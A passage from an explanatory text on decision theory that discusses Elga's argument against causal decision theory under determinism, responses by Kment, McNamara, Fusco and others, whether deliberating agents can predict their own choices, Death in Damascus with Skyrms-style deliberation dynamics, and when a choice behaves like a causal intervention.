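The dashes mark impossible combinations, which have probability 0, and the other probabilities in each row add up to 1. If $H$ and $D$ are both true, the hand goes up. If $D$ is true and the hand goes up, the state of the world in 1900 must have been one that leads to this, so $H$ is true.

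The first verdict requires raising the hand to have the higher value in the bet on the laws:

$$d+f<a.$$

The second requires not raising it to have the higher value in Newcomb on the past:

$$M(a+b)<Md+T(d+e+f).$$

Since $d+e+f=1$, this simplifies to $a+b-d<T/M$. It must hold for all positive $M$ and $T$, however small $T/M$ is, so $a+b-d$ can't be positive. Therefore $a\le d-b$, and the two results combine to give

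$$d+f<a\le d-b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b+f<0.$$

But $b$ and $f$ are probabilities, and probabilities can't be negative. No supposition function delivers both verdicts.

With the scientist's numbers, each theory gets one case wrong. Let $P(D)$ be 0.9, let the agent be equally likely to raise the hand or not, and let $H$ have probability 1/2 if $D$ is false, whether or not the agent raises the hand. Lewis's account of supposition gives $a=0.45$, $d=0.5$ and $f=0.05$. It gets Newcomb on the past right but favours denying $D$ by 0.55 to 0.45. Conditioning gives $a=0.9$ and $d=f=0.05$, so EDT endorses $D$ by 0.9 to 0.1. But if $M$ is 1,000,000 and $T$ is 1,000, EDT favours raising the hand in Newcomb on the past, by 950,000 to 51,000.

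Elga adds a corollary about CDT's instruction to hold fixed whatever the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the agent tries to keep $D$ at 0.9 and $H$ at its present credence, whichever option they are considering. With $D$ at 0.9, $H$ must have a probability of at least 0.9 if the hand goes up and at most 0.1 if it stays down, so the agent can't keep $H$ at the same value for both options.

In general, holding $H$ fixed requires $a+b=d$, and holding $D$ fixed requires $a=e=P(D)$. Substituting these into $d+e+f=1$ gives

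$$P(D)=a=\frac{1-b-f}{2}\le\frac12.$$

An agent who holds both propositions fixed can therefore be at most 50% confident in the deterministic theory. This seems an absurd limit for a decision theory to place on anyone's opinion about physics.

### Combinations with no utility

The philosopher Toby Solomon argues that the possibility of a predetermined choice causes trouble even without unusual bets. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem has the following credences.

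| State | Credence | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined to take one, million present | 0.4 | $1,000,000 | ? |
| Determined to take both, box empty | 0.4 | ? | $1,000 |
| Not determined, million present | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Not determined, box empty | 0.1 | $0 | $1,000 |

The question marks stand for contradictions, such as taking one box when the past and the laws entail taking both. A contradiction corresponds to no outcome, so it has no utility. But CDT weights each state by the agent's credence in it, whichever option is being evaluated, so each contradiction gets a weight of 0.4. Each option's sum then includes 0.4 times an undefined number, so neither option has an expected utility. Hedden, whom McNamara quotes, makes the same point about Lewis's causal hypotheses. Treating options as inner decisions, as Hedden does elsewhere, doesn't help, because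 the past and the laws can determine a decision too.

Solomon sees three possible solutions, each with a serious drawback. One is for the agent to always assume that the choice isn't predetermined. Then only the last two rows matter, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, but the agent has to ignore a possibility they consider 80% likely.

The agent could instead give the contradictions a weight of zero and rescale the other weights. Taking one box is then worth 0.5/0.6 of a million, or about $833,000, and taking both is worth about $168,000. This abandons the reasoning that supported taking both boxes regardless of what the agent believes. If the other proportions stay the same, even a credence in predetermination just above about 0.2% is enough to favour one box.

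The third way is to replace each question mark with what would have happened. An agent determined to take both boxes would have found the opaque box empty if they had taken it alone, so the question mark in the "take one box" column becomes $0, and the one in the other column becomes $1,001,000. Taking both is again better by $1,000, but the agent's evaluation now includes impossible outcomes, which is what went wrong in Ahmed's bet on the past.

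### Giving impossible combinations a value

Williamson and Sandgren defend a version of the third way for bets on the laws. They think the scientist should consider just two states, that L is true and that L is false. If the scientist has credence 0.9 in L, endorsing L then scores 0.9 and denying it scores 0.1. To justify holding L fixed, they propose two alternatives to Lewis's account.

The first option, which they take from Daniel Nolan, allows the closest world to be an impossible one. It has our past and our laws, but the agent does what these rule out. Its impossibilities should be as few and as local as possible. A world in which Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer to ours than one in which every proposition is true. The drawback is that the agent must assign utilities to contradictory worlds. Ordinary logical inferences also fail, since the past and the laws would have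 been the same and the choice different, though these can't all be true together.

The second proposal makes the bet about whether L is true of our world. That is what scientists care about when they argue about L, not whether it is true of some other world in which they argue differently. If the scientist had denied L, a miracle would have made L false in that other world, but L would still be true of ours, so the denial would have been wrong. This avoids contradictory worlds, but someone could insist on a bet about whichever world the choice would lead to. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet isn't a coherent decision problem, because the choice would affect how winning depends on the choice, but this won't convince anyone who finds the bet intelligible.

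Dmitri Gallow also changes the theory of conditionals. He uses causal models to avoid both miracles and changes to the past. By Elga's corollary, a theory that holds both the past and the laws fixed must give up ordinary credences over possible worlds for an agent who is confident of determinism. Giving up those credences is a substantial change to probability theory to make because of an unusual bet.

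Making the laws robust also creates a problem. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that loses $10 if the agent actually takes it and wins $100 if the agent actually doesn't, while declining it pays nothing. An agent with credence 0.2 that they will take the bet would value taking it at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 100 = $78, even though nobody who takes the bet can win it. Williamson and Sandgren accept that standard CDT gets this wrong, and recommend combining their treatment of the laws with a rule that excludes impossible combinations.

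### Leaving impossible combinations out

That rule comes from an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, who call the theory Selective Causal Decision Theory. If the agent knows that an option and a state could occur together only by violating the laws, the agent ignores that combination when evaluating the option:

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A\text{ and }K\text{ can occur together})\,u(A\ \&\ K).$$

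In the bet on the past, an agent who is certain of L can't both raise the arm and win, so raising it is worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1. The rule also helps a scientist who learns that L, if true, determines that the scientist won't endorse L. However likely L is, endorsing it can't be right, so the scientist should not endorse it.

Solomon replies that excluding combinations and rescaling is mathematically the same as giving them zero weight. The theory therefore has the same drawback as the second way out, and can recommend taking only one box to someone who thinks the choice might be predetermined.

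Kment objects that excluding only the outcomes an option cannot lead to is not enough, because an option may be able to lead to an outcome even if one of the routes to it is impossible. Suppose a coin landed heads yesterday with probability 0.4. Raising an arm wins $1 if the coin landed heads or if the past and the laws determine that the arm stays down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws determine that the arm stays down. An agent certain of determinism should keep the arm down, which wins with probability 0.6, while raising it wins with probability 0.4. But either option can win or lose, so the rule excludes nothing and recommends raising the arm. Excluding impossible combinations of options and states does better if each state specifies both how the coin landed and what the agent is determined to do. The theory then needs a reason to divide the states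 that finely.

In Kment's theory, an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with everything the choice doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. Under determinism, only the option the agent will take is compatible with these facts, so assuming that an option is compatible with them amounts to assuming that the agent takes it. The theory then agrees with EDT. If nothing determines the choice, the assumption adds no information, and the theory agrees with CDT. An agent who is unsure whether the choice is determined takes a weighted average of the two evaluations.

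Kment uses an example with two buttons to explain the focus on facts that the choice doesn't affect rather than on what the choice causes. If someone presses their button, the world will improve. If they don't, Mary will press hers later and the world will improve anyway. Pressing first would cause the improvement, but someone who cares only that the world improves has no reason to press.

This theory gives the right verdict on the bet on the past and usually implies that the scientist should endorse L. But Kment accepts an exception. Suppose there is a 60% chance that L is true and determines that the agent denies it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that the agent asserts it, and a 30% chance that L is false and leaves the choice open. When evaluating whether to assert L, the agent ignores the first possibility, so asserting L has a 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 chance of being right. When evaluating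 whether to deny L, the agent ignores the second, so denying L has a 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 chance of being right. The theory therefore implies that the agent should deny L despite having credence 0.7 in it.

The theory's advice can also change abruptly. Suppose someone in Newcomb's problem has credence 0.5 in the million and the predictor is 99% reliable. If the agent is certain that earlier facts give one of the options a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine the choice, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. If the agent becomes certain that the facts do determine the choice, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising, because there is also a jump in the credences conditional on each option being compatible with the facts. That explains the mathematics, but the result is still hard to accept as advice,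 because no one choosing between the boxes can tell whether their brain has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something else.

### Supposing differently in different decisions

Elga's proof uses the same credences and supposition function in both cases. A theory can avoid the contradiction by changing either from one decision to the next.

McNamara changes how the agent makes suppositions, arguing that the meaning of conditionals depends on context. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. It seems true that they would have won if they had accepted, which means holding the result of the toss fixed. But it doesn't seem true that they would have won if the tosser had used a different coin. McNamara concludes that people hold fixed the answer to whatever question is salient, as long as the choice doesn't affect the answer and each answer leaves every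 option possible.

In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent should take both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so the scientist should endorse L. The bet on the past raises two questions. The first, whether H is true, favours raising the arm. The second is whether L is true and, if not, whether H is true.

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
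|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

An agent almost certain of L will conclude from this table that they should keep the arm down. The agent can't hold both answers fixed, because H and L together rule out raising it, so McNamara holds neither fixed. A result about the probabilities of conditionals then implies that the theory agrees with EDT, so keeping the arm down is worth about $1 and raising it about −$1.

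This account depends heavily on which questions a decision raises. A player in Newcomb's problem could ask whether the predictor is accurate, and holding that answer fixed would favour taking one box. McNamara replies that the answer depends on the choice, because the player has the power to make the prediction wrong. The case is less clear if the predictor calculates the choice from L with equipment that never fails. Whether L is true doesn't depend on the player, and if L is true, taking one box yields the million. The two questions would compete here too, and the theory would seem to recommend taking one box.

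In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco instead lets the agent's credences change during deliberation. An agent can become more confident of choosing an option, and so more confident that a reliable predictor foresaw that choice. Fusco imagines someone with credence 0.75 that they will stay in Hoboken and 0.25 that they will go to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw them staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw them going. The expected value of staying is 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and that of going is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, the person then becomes more confident of staying, which makes staying look even better.

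Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if it foresaw them staying, and that another $5 is waiting in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, in which going is better by $5 whatever the predictor foresaw, so the same person becomes more confident of going. They start both deliberations with the same credences and finish with different ones. Fusco argues that Elga's two cases work similarly. An agent could start with the same credences in both cases but choose with different ones, endorsing the laws in one case and taking the extra $T$ in the other.

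An opponent can offer both bets at once, so that the agent has only one set of credences. Fusco answers that adding the prizes together creates a different decision. Unless the extra $T$ is worth more than the prize for being right about the laws, neither option is better in every state, so a causal theorist isn't committed to keeping the hand down.

That is a good reply to the combined bet, but the bet on the laws is still a problem by itself. On Lewis's account of supposition, denying $D$ beats endorsing it by exactly the agent's credence that $D$ is false, however confident the agent is of either choice. With credence 0.9 in $D$, the difference is 0.1. Fusco's reply therefore also needs a different account of supposition, which Fusco mostly leaves unspecified.

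### Rejecting the choices or accepting the verdicts

James Joyce denies that the bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem. He argues that if L is true, one of the two options was never possible, so the agent isn't choosing between them. As Kment and Fusco describe the view, the agent should therefore compare the options only on the assumption that L is false. Raising the arm is then better whether or not H is true, so CDT's original advice stands.

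Kment's objection is a bet on determinism itself.

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

An agent who ignores the first column will bet against determinism to gain $1, even if they are almost certain that this will cost them $1 million. Joyce's view also implies that someone who believes in determinism has nothing to deliberate about, although earlier causes could determine a choice by making the person deliberate and reach a decision. Fusco is more sympathetic to Joyce, and thinks there is reason to doubt that an agent is making a decision if they can't even choose which option to believe they are bringing about.

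Elga describes other ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. Adam Bales is sympathetic to the idea that, under determinism, a choice could influence the laws. This is most plausible if laws are only summaries of everything that happens, including what people choose. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory doesn't use a supposition function and gives both verdicts Elga wanted, but it faces counterexamples.

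Evidential theorists have the simplest reply. They accept Ahmed's verdicts and reject the demand to keep the hand down in Newcomb on the past. EDT conditions on each option, so it gives no weight to impossible combinations. It tells the scientist to endorse L and the other agent to keep the arm down, without special rules for determinism. Kment, McNamara, and Williamson and Sandgren agree with EDT about the bet on the past, though they reject it elsewhere.

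However, EDT treats every correlation between a choice and its causes in the same way. Keeping the arm down is evidence for H because, given L, one entails the other, whereas abstaining from a harmless cigarette is evidence against the cancer gene only because carriers usually smoke. EDT counts both as reasons, so anyone who adopts it because of Ahmed's bets must also accept its recommendation not to smoke.

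## Can an agent predict its own choice while deciding?

Someone who thinks the smoking gene influences their choice can calculate how likely they are to smoke. In the earlier example, 30% of people have the gene, and 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, so the probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. But some philosophers hold that a person who is still deciding whether to smoke shouldn't have any credence about whether they will. If they are right, the person can't use a causal graph that includes both the probability of the gene and its influence on the choice, because together these imply the 0.38. The simplest remedy is to delete the arrow from the gene to the choice, which would support the intervention assumption without requiring the claim that choices have no causes.

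### Levi and Spohn's thesis

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction." In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) claims that an agent choosing among options must regard each one as a serious possibility, which means that nothing the agent is certain of rules it out. He also claims that the agent shouldn't assign a probability to any of the options. This restriction on probabilities applies only to the choice the agent is making now, so a smoker deciding whether to buy a packet of cigarettes may still estimate how likely they would be to finish it if they bought it.

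Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, defends the ban on agents assigning probabilities to their own options by arguing that these probabilities would be useless. An agent considers what each option would lead to and how much it would like the results, then chooses the option it likes most, regardless of how probable that option was. People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", but Spohn thinks they mean they are unlikely to face a situation in which wearing shorts would be best.

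The ban spreads to everything that the agent believes to be correlated with its choice. If $A$ is an option and $E$ an event whose probability differs depending on whether the agent takes $A$, then

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

In the smoking example, the probability of cancer is 0.34 overall, 0.605 for smokers and 0.177 for non-smokers. The formula gives the probability of smoking as (0.34 − 0.177)/(0.605 − 0.177), which is 0.38 again. So a smoker who gives up their credence in smoking must also give up their overall credence in cancer, but they can keep the conditional probabilities, 0.605 and 0.177.

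Evidential decision theory (EDT) needs only the probabilities of outcomes given options. Levi thinks the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choice while deciding refutes Jeffrey's system, which assigns a probability to every proposition, but he accepts theories that use only these conditional probabilities. The ban is a bigger problem for causal decision theory (CDT), which weights causal hypotheses by the agent's present credences. Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that an agent who thinks these hypotheses are correlated with its choice can't have credences in them if it has none about the choice. This may not matter in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent's credence that the million is there. In other cases CDT can't give advice without credences in the causal hypotheses.

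### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's main argument for the ban relies on the common idea that bets measure credences. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 should be willing to pay up to $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains. The person's betting rate is this fair price of $7 divided by the $10 prize, or 0.7.

Suppose someone who prefers red wine to white is choosing between them, and a friend offers them a bet that pays $10 if they choose red. If the bet costs $9.99, they can buy it, choose red, and end up with the wine they prefer and an extra cent. So they should pay any price up to $10, which makes their betting rate for red 1. If credences are betting rates, they must be certain that they will choose red. But then white isn't a serious possibility, and so isn't an option. The same reasoning eliminates every inferior option in every decision, so a theory of rational choice has nothing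 left to rule out. Levi concludes that agents shouldn't have credences about their options.

Spohn argues instead that betting rates for one's own acts don't exist. Suppose the person would switch to white for any gain above $4. They should pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if they choose white, because they can gain $5. They should refuse to pay $4 for a bet that returns $6, because they can gain only $2. Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so whether the person should accept depends on the size of the gain, not the odds.

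Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that Levi has shown only that the wine drinker would buy the bet and choose red, not that they would buy the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi answers that the wine drinker controls both the bet and the choice, so has no reason for such doubts. Rabinowicz largely concedes this. He accepts that deliberating agents have no ordinary betting rates for their options, and concludes that betting rates are sometimes a bad measure of credence.

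That conclusion seems right, because bets can fail to measure confidence even when no decision is involved. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he accepted a bet that paid a million dollars for doing so, because thinking about the money would keep him awake. Offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, and offering someone a bet on their own choice does the same.

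Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that avoids this interference. The wine drinker promises to buy or sell the $10 bet on red at a stated price, whichever the other party demands, without knowing which it will be. The promise therefore gives them no extra reason to choose red or white. If the drinker's credence in red is 0.7 and the price is $7, buying and selling are both worth 0.7 × $10 − $7 = $0. At $6, buying is worth $1 and selling is worth −$1. A cautious agent who judges the promise by its worse side will accept only at $7, so the credence of 0.7 affects what they would do. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant about what the other party wants.

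### Do credences disappear during deliberation?

Hájek finds it odd that a person could have a credence of 0.5 in ordering red wine tonight, lose it on opening the menu, and get a new one after choosing. Opening a menu isn't evidence that the earlier estimate was wrong. The person would also lack some credences about other people. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. In another of his examples, someone studies a file on an anonymous agent, forms credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that the file is about them. It would be strange if this discovery made them lose those credences.

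Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. A split-flap airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while the flaps are turning. If Miss Marple was 75% confident at noon that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden thinking about new evidence, it would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident. Deliberation is also an updating process that takes time. This comparison makes the gaps less strange but doesn't show that they are necessary, since a faster board would have shorter gaps and a board with a second display would have none.

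Liu and Price get a stronger result from the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. Someone who asks themselves "Do I believe that it will rain?" normally answers by thinking about the weather, not by studying their own behaviour. A guest at a bed and breakfast who is asked "Will you have toast?" likewise thinks about toast. If the owner then asks "And do you expect to order toast today?", the guest can only take this as the same question. Liu and Price conclude that people can't treat their choice as something to forecast from evidence while they are making it. Their version of the thesis still allows people to remember earlier forecasts and to have credences that come from partly made decisions.

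This leaves little disagreement with Joyce, who defends credences about one's own choices but also thinks that reasoning of the form "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always a mistake. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that deliberating agents create their own evidence about what they will do, and that this can outweigh any earlier correlation. For example, a smoker firmly inclined to abstain has better evidence about whether they will smoke the next cigarette than statistics about the gene provide. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) goes further and argues that people may move directly from their reasons for doing something to the view that they will do it, without evidence that they are reliable.

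The restricted thesis is plausible, but it gives only weak support to the intervention assumption. The thesis concerns what a person can attend to while deciding, and a choice can have causes that the person isn't attending to. A smoker can think about nothing but the pros and cons of smoking while a gene affects how much weight they give the pros. The thesis also gives other people no reason to leave the gene out when they model the smoker.

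### A device that does the opposite

An agent who hears a prediction can also make it false. Even a simple circuit can do this. Suppose a lamp is wired to a switch with two positions, "the lamp will be on" and "the lamp will be off". Someone announces a prediction by setting the switch, and the circuit then puts the lamp in the other state. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. For an announced prediction $p$ to be right, the lamp's response $f(p)$ must equal $p$. But $f(\text{on})=\text{off}$ and $f(\text{off})=\text{on}$, so no announced prediction can be right.

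In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael considers an intelligence imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It knows the position and motion of every particle, so it can predict everything in a deterministic universe. Ismael asks what would happen if the intelligence had to tell a counterpredictive device what it predicts the device will do. It seems that the intelligence should be able to predict the device, and that the device should be able to defy the prediction.

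The puzzle disappears once we count the announcement as part of the state of the world. Determinism implies that the laws and the complete state, including the position of the switch, fix what the lamp does. It doesn't imply that anyone can set the switch to match the lamp. The intelligence may know that announcing "on" will turn the lamp off, but it can't correctly announce what the lamp will do.

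An observer can predict the lamp if they keep the prediction to themselves. Someone who sees a friend set the switch to "on" can write "off" on a piece of paper and be right every time. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell has suggested a stronger limit, that full information about a free agent and its situation won't always make its choice predictable, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The lamp doesn't support this, because it is completely predictable to anyone who doesn't have to enter their prediction on its switch.

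The device is relevant to deliberation because agents can't easily hide their predictions from themselves. If someone always does the opposite of whatever they expect to do, they can't correctly expect to do anything in particular. But few agents are like this. A parent who expects to pull a child out of the road will still pull the child back. (Agents that reason about proofs of their own behaviour run into a related problem.)

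Even a contrary agent may be able to have an accurate credence if the credence can lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the lamp's switch is a dial that can be set to any probability $p$ of the lamp being on, and the circuit uses a randomiser to turn the lamp on with probability $1-p$. Then setting the dial to 0.5 makes the probability 0.5. More generally, if the true probability $f(p)$ varies continuously with $p$, at least one setting is accurate. The difference $f(p)-p$ can't be negative at $p=0$ or positive at $p=1$, so it must be zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1. If the lamp instead jumps from on to off at some value of $p$, there may be no accurate setting.

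### Deliberation as a change in credences

Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) describes agents who look for such a point. The agent starts undecided, with credences about which option it will take. It calculates each option's expected utility and the average of these utilities, weighted by its current credences. It then becomes more confident that it will take any option that is better than this average, and calculates again. In many decisions the credence in one option rises towards 1. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have used this approach to defend CDT in cases where its advice seems to undermine itself.

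Rabinowicz and Hájek both count the approach as evidence against Spohn, because under it the agent's credences about its options play a role in the decision. They affect the agent's credences about things that are correlated with the choice, but don't by themselves make an option better or worse.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes someone who may take the left or the right of two boxes. Both contain $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw the person taking the left one, and $10 if it foresaw them taking the right one. As the person inclines towards the left box, they should become more confident that both contain $100, but their inclination doesn't change what is in the boxes. A causal theorist therefore thinks the person has no reason to prefer either box.

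### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's Death in Damascus is the standard case in which CDT's advice keeps changing. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already written either Damascus or Aleppo in an appointment book, based on a prediction of where the traveller will be. If they are in the same city, the traveller dies.

Let Death's prediction be right with probability 0.9 whichever city the traveller chooses. Survival is worth 100, dying is worth 0, and the journey to Aleppo costs 8. If $x$ is the traveller's credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death will be there is $0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.8x$. The causal expected utilities are

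$$U(\text{stay})=100(0.1+0.8x)=10+80x,$$

$$U(\text{go})=100(0.9-0.8x)-8=82-80x.$$

If the traveller is certain that he will stay, going is better by 82 to 10. If he is certain that he will go, staying is better by 90 to 2. CDT therefore recommends the opposite of whatever he becomes certain of doing, much like the lamp. EDT doesn't have this problem. It recommends staying, because his chance of survival is 0.1 whichever city he chooses, which makes staying worth 10 and going worth 2.

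To follow his deliberation, we need a rule for revising $x$. One of Skyrms's rules starts from the average value of the present state, $\bar U=x\,U(\text{go})+(1-x)\,U(\text{stay})$. If option $A$ is better than this average, the agent's new credence in choosing it is

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\frac{k\,P(A)+U(A)-\bar U}{k+U(A)-\bar U},$$

and the credence in the other option falls to match. The number $k$ measures caution, and a larger $k$ means smaller steps. Let $k$ be 100 and let the traveller start with credence 0.1 in going. Going is then worth 74, staying 18, and the average is 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 18 = 23.6. Going is better than the average by 50.4, so the new credence is (10 + 50.4)/(100 + 50.4), or about 0.402. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

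| Revisions | Credence in going | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 74.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 0.402 | 49.9 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 0.428 | 47.8 | 44.2 |
| 3 | 0.439 | 46.9 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 46.2 | 45.8 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

The credence settles at 0.45, where $10+80x=82-80x$ and both options are worth 46. It is below one half because of the cost of the journey. A traveller who starts with credence 0.9 in going also settles at 0.45, moving to 0.546 after one revision and 0.504 after two.

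Whether the traveller settles depends on his caution. With $k$ at 10, the first revision takes him from 0.1 to 0.85 and the next takes him back to 0.13. He then swings between about 0.13 and 0.84 forever. The resting point is still at 0.45, but he keeps overshooting it. CDT does not specify the value of $k$, so showing that agents will reach a stable state requires an extra assumption about how they deliberate.

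### Has the traveller decided anything?

At the resting point, the traveller has credence 0.45 that he will go to Aleppo and 0.55 that he will stay, and no reason to revise either. Arntzenius counts this as a mixed decision, which, in Hájek's summary, consists in having particular credences about one's options when rational deliberation ends. An ordinary decision, by contrast, leaves a person certain or nearly certain of what they will do. A mixed decision also doesn't involve tossing a weighted coin. The traveller can't partly go and partly stay, so something other than his credences must still determine which he does.

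Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), accepts that something else must break the tie. On his view, the traveller should evaluate the options using his credences at the resting point, where he has taken into account everything he can learn by deliberating. Both options are then equally good, and he may pick either. But picking also gives him information. If he picks Damascus and becomes certain that he will stay, going is again worth 82 and staying 10. He can stick to his choice only if he stops deliberating before he uses that information.

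Gallow's two-box example makes it harder to equate deciding with reaching a resting point. Both boxes always contain the same amount, so neither is better than the average, and the rule never changes the agent's credences. Someone who starts with credence 0.3 in taking the left box is therefore at rest before deliberating, and it would be odd to conclude that they have already decided.

It seems better to treat the resting point as the end of the traveller's evaluation, after which he still has to choose. Whatever makes that choice must be predictable, because Death is right 90% of the time. Someone who knew the traveller's credences and read "Aleppo" in the appointment book should have credence (0.9 × 0.45)/0.46, or about 0.88, that he will go to Aleppo. If the book said "Damascus", that credence should be 0.045/0.54, or about 0.08. An outside observer who has read the book can therefore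 forecast the choice much better than the traveller can, as long as the observer doesn't show him the book. If the traveller saw it, he would go to the other city.

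## When does a physical choice behave like an intervention?

If an insurer treats smoking as an intervention when a gene influences both smoking and cancer, the insurer's forecast of cancer will be wrong. The size of the error depends on how much the choice reveals about its causes and how much those causes affect the outcome.

### The size of the error

Let $a$ be a choice, $o$ an outcome and $U$ their common causes, with possible values $u$. In the smoking example, $U$ is the gene. If $U$ includes every common cause, then among people with the same value of $U$, those who choose $a$ get the outcome just as often as they would if an experimenter had imposed $a$ on them. Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they weight these groups. Conditioning uses each group's share of the people who choose $a$, and intervening uses its share of the whole population:

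$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_u P(o\mid a,u)\,P(u\mid a),\qquad P(o\mid do(a))=\sum_u P(o\mid a,u)\,P(u).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the error of the intervention assumption:

$$\sum_u P(o\mid a,u)\,\big[P(u\mid a)-P(u)\big].$$

About 63% of smokers carry the gene, compared with 30% of everyone. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.1, so the error for smokers is

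$$0.9\,(0.63-0.30)+0.1\,(0.37-0.70)\approx 0.27.$$

This is the difference between the 0.61 from conditioning and the 0.34 from an intervention. For non-smokers, the intervention figure is about 0.16 too high.

If the choice is independent of the common causes, $P(u\mid a)=P(u)$ for every $u$ and the error is zero. The choice can still have causes. Suppose a doctor running a trial uses a computer's random number generator to decide who gets a drug. The generator is a deterministic program, so each assignment has causes. But those causes have nothing to do with the patients' health, so the assignment works as an intervention.

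### When a coin makes most of the choices

Suppose an independent fair coin determines nine choices in ten, and the gene influences the rest as before. Carriers then smoke with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, and non-carriers with probability 0.47. Smoking is now only weak evidence of the gene, and the error for smokers falls to about 0.02. The last two columns below give the expected utilities under EDT, with the pleasure of smoking worth 1 and cancer worth −100.

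| Choices made by the coin | Smokers with the gene | Smokers who get cancer | Error | EDT: smoke | EDT: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.61 | 0.27 | −59.5 | −17.7 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.45 | 0.11 | −44.5 | −25.0 |
| 90% | 33% | 0.36 | 0.02 | −35.1 | −32.0 |
| 99% | 30% | 0.34 | 0.002 | −33.2 | −33.8 |
| All | 30% | 0.34 | 0 | −33.0 | −34.0 |

An error of 0.02 would probably be acceptable to an insurer. But EDT still recommends abstaining with an error of that size, because even a small difference in the probability of cancer outweighs a small pleasure. EDT recommends smoking only when the coin makes more than about 97.5% of the choices. CDT gives −33 for smoking and −34 for abstaining in every row, since abstaining doesn't remove the gene from anyone.

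The error formula measures how well the intervention assumption describes an agent, not whether the correlation should guide the choice. The two theories can disagree about that even when they agree on every probability in the table. In Newcomb's problem, an even smaller departure from the intervention assumption can change which choice EDT recommends. Suppose a coin settles the choice 90% of the time, and the predictor is 99% accurate about ordinary choices but can only guess how the coin will land. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.549, so EDT values taking one box at $549,000 and taking both at $452,000.

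Another drawback of the coin is that, like a random muscle twitch, it doesn't respond to the agent's beliefs or desires. A physical choice that was both rational and like an intervention would have to depend on the agent's reasons, and those reasons would have to be uncorrelated with the other causes of the outcome.

### Noise and small internal differences

Deterministic systems can produce results much like coin tosses. A standard example is the baker's map, which stretches a square, squeezes it, cuts it and stacks the pieces. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) uses a tenfold version, in which each step moves the first decimal digit of a point's horizontal position $x$ to the front of its vertical position $y$. For example, a point at $x=0.374$ and $y=0.5$ moves to $x=0.74$ and $y=0.35$, and then to $x=0.4$ and $y=0.735$.

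The map loses no information, so it can also be run backwards. But an observer who can see only the first digit of $x$ reads 3, then 7, then 4, and for most starting points the readings look like throws of a ten-sided die. Someone who knows $x$ to six decimal places can predict six readings but knows nothing about the seventh.

People may be sensitive to small internal differences in a similar way. Rovelli (2020) points out in *Agency in Physics* that a large-scale description of a person and their surroundings fits a huge number of microscopic states, and that tiny differences between these states can lead to different choices.

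However, a choice can be unpredictable without being independent. The smoking example is already noisy, since a fifth of carriers don't smoke and a fifth of non-carriers do, but the error is still 0.27. More noise would reduce the error, but it would also make people worse at acting on their reasons.

### A reversible world with an arrow of time

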